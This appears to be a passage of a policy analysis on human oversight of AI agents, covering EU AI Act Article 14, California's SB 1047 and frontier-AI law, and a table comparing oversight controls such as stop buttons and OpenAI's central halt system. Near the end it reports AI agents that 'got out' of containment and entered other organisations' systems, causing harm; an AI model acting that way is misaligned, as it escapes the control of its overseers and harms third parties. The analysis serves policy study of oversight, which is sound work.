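Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who supplies a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and marking exams.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supplier must enable the people doing the oversight to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
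- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use, so a more autonomous agent may need stronger oversight. Under a separate article, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover most of what researchers ask for in a good overseer and require much more than an approval prompt.

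However, the Act doesn't require anyone to measure whether the overseer catches mistakes. Suppose a recruiter uses an agent that ranks 200 applicants a week. The supplier provides clear instructions, a warning about automation bias, a way to change the ranking and a stop button. The recruiter accepts every ranking for a year, including a few that are badly unfair. The supplier may still have met its design duties, and the employer may be able to show that it chose and trained a suitable person. Green's criticism of policies that assume people can oversee algorithms applies here too.

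The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how often a trained person using the controls notices a wrong output or how long that person takes to stop the system. Suppliers could measure both in their own tests, and technical standards could require the figures, but the Act sets no minimum for either.

Its most demanding rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The second check helps only if the two people make different mistakes. If each misses half of the false matches independently, a quarter get past both, but if they miss the same ones, half do.

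None of this yet governs agents at work. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards for complying were late. The EU's lawmakers then agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Companies may start complying early because they design products years ahead, but they have also seen the deadline move.

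Even after those dates, many agents will fall outside Article 14. An agent that writes software or books holidays isn't normally high-risk under the Act, even if it could badly damage its owner's files. The same agent could be covered if an employer used it to rank job applicants.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish, but it doesn't require a shutdown system. Two years after the veto, OpenAI built a similar system for its own research, though no law required it to.

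### Market, harm and law

The controls differ in who chose them and in whom they protect.

| Control | Who chose it | Most likely reason | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off on production changes | Corporate buyers | Unknown, perhaps earlier failures | The buyer and its customers |
| Automated check on routine actions | Anthropic | Users were ignoring prompts or switching them off | The user |
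| Central halt for research models | OpenAI | Incidents | OpenAI and outsiders |
| Training models to accept shutdown | Microsoft, in a draft | Wider concern about human control | Users and the public |
| Override and stop control for high-risk systems | EU lawmakers | Risks to safety and rights | People the system makes decisions about |

Market demand best explains the first two controls. A company that signs off on changes protects its own business, and a developer who gets fewer prompts saves time, so both have reasons to choose products and procedures that provide these controls. The phrase "demand for control" fits the companies, which wanted to keep a decision, but not the many developers who wanted to stop making one.

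OpenAI introduced its halt system after agents had caused harm. The organisations whose systems the agents entered had not bought those agents and could not have insisted on better containment beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the market still worked, because OpenAI lost weeks of training and its reputation suffered, which gave it a strong reason to improve. That is fair, but the pressure came after the agents had got out, and it was strong partly because the companies disclosed what had happened, so a less visible failure might have changed nothing.

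Lawmakers have so far contributed least to the controls that agents have, although the prospect of regulation may have encouraged some of the voluntary ones. This mainly affects how long the controls last. The SEC requires brokers to have order limits, so a broker can't drop them when they become inconvenient. OpenAI, however, could remove Control Room or let its 35 seconds become five minutes. California's law would hold the company to its published framework, but a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.
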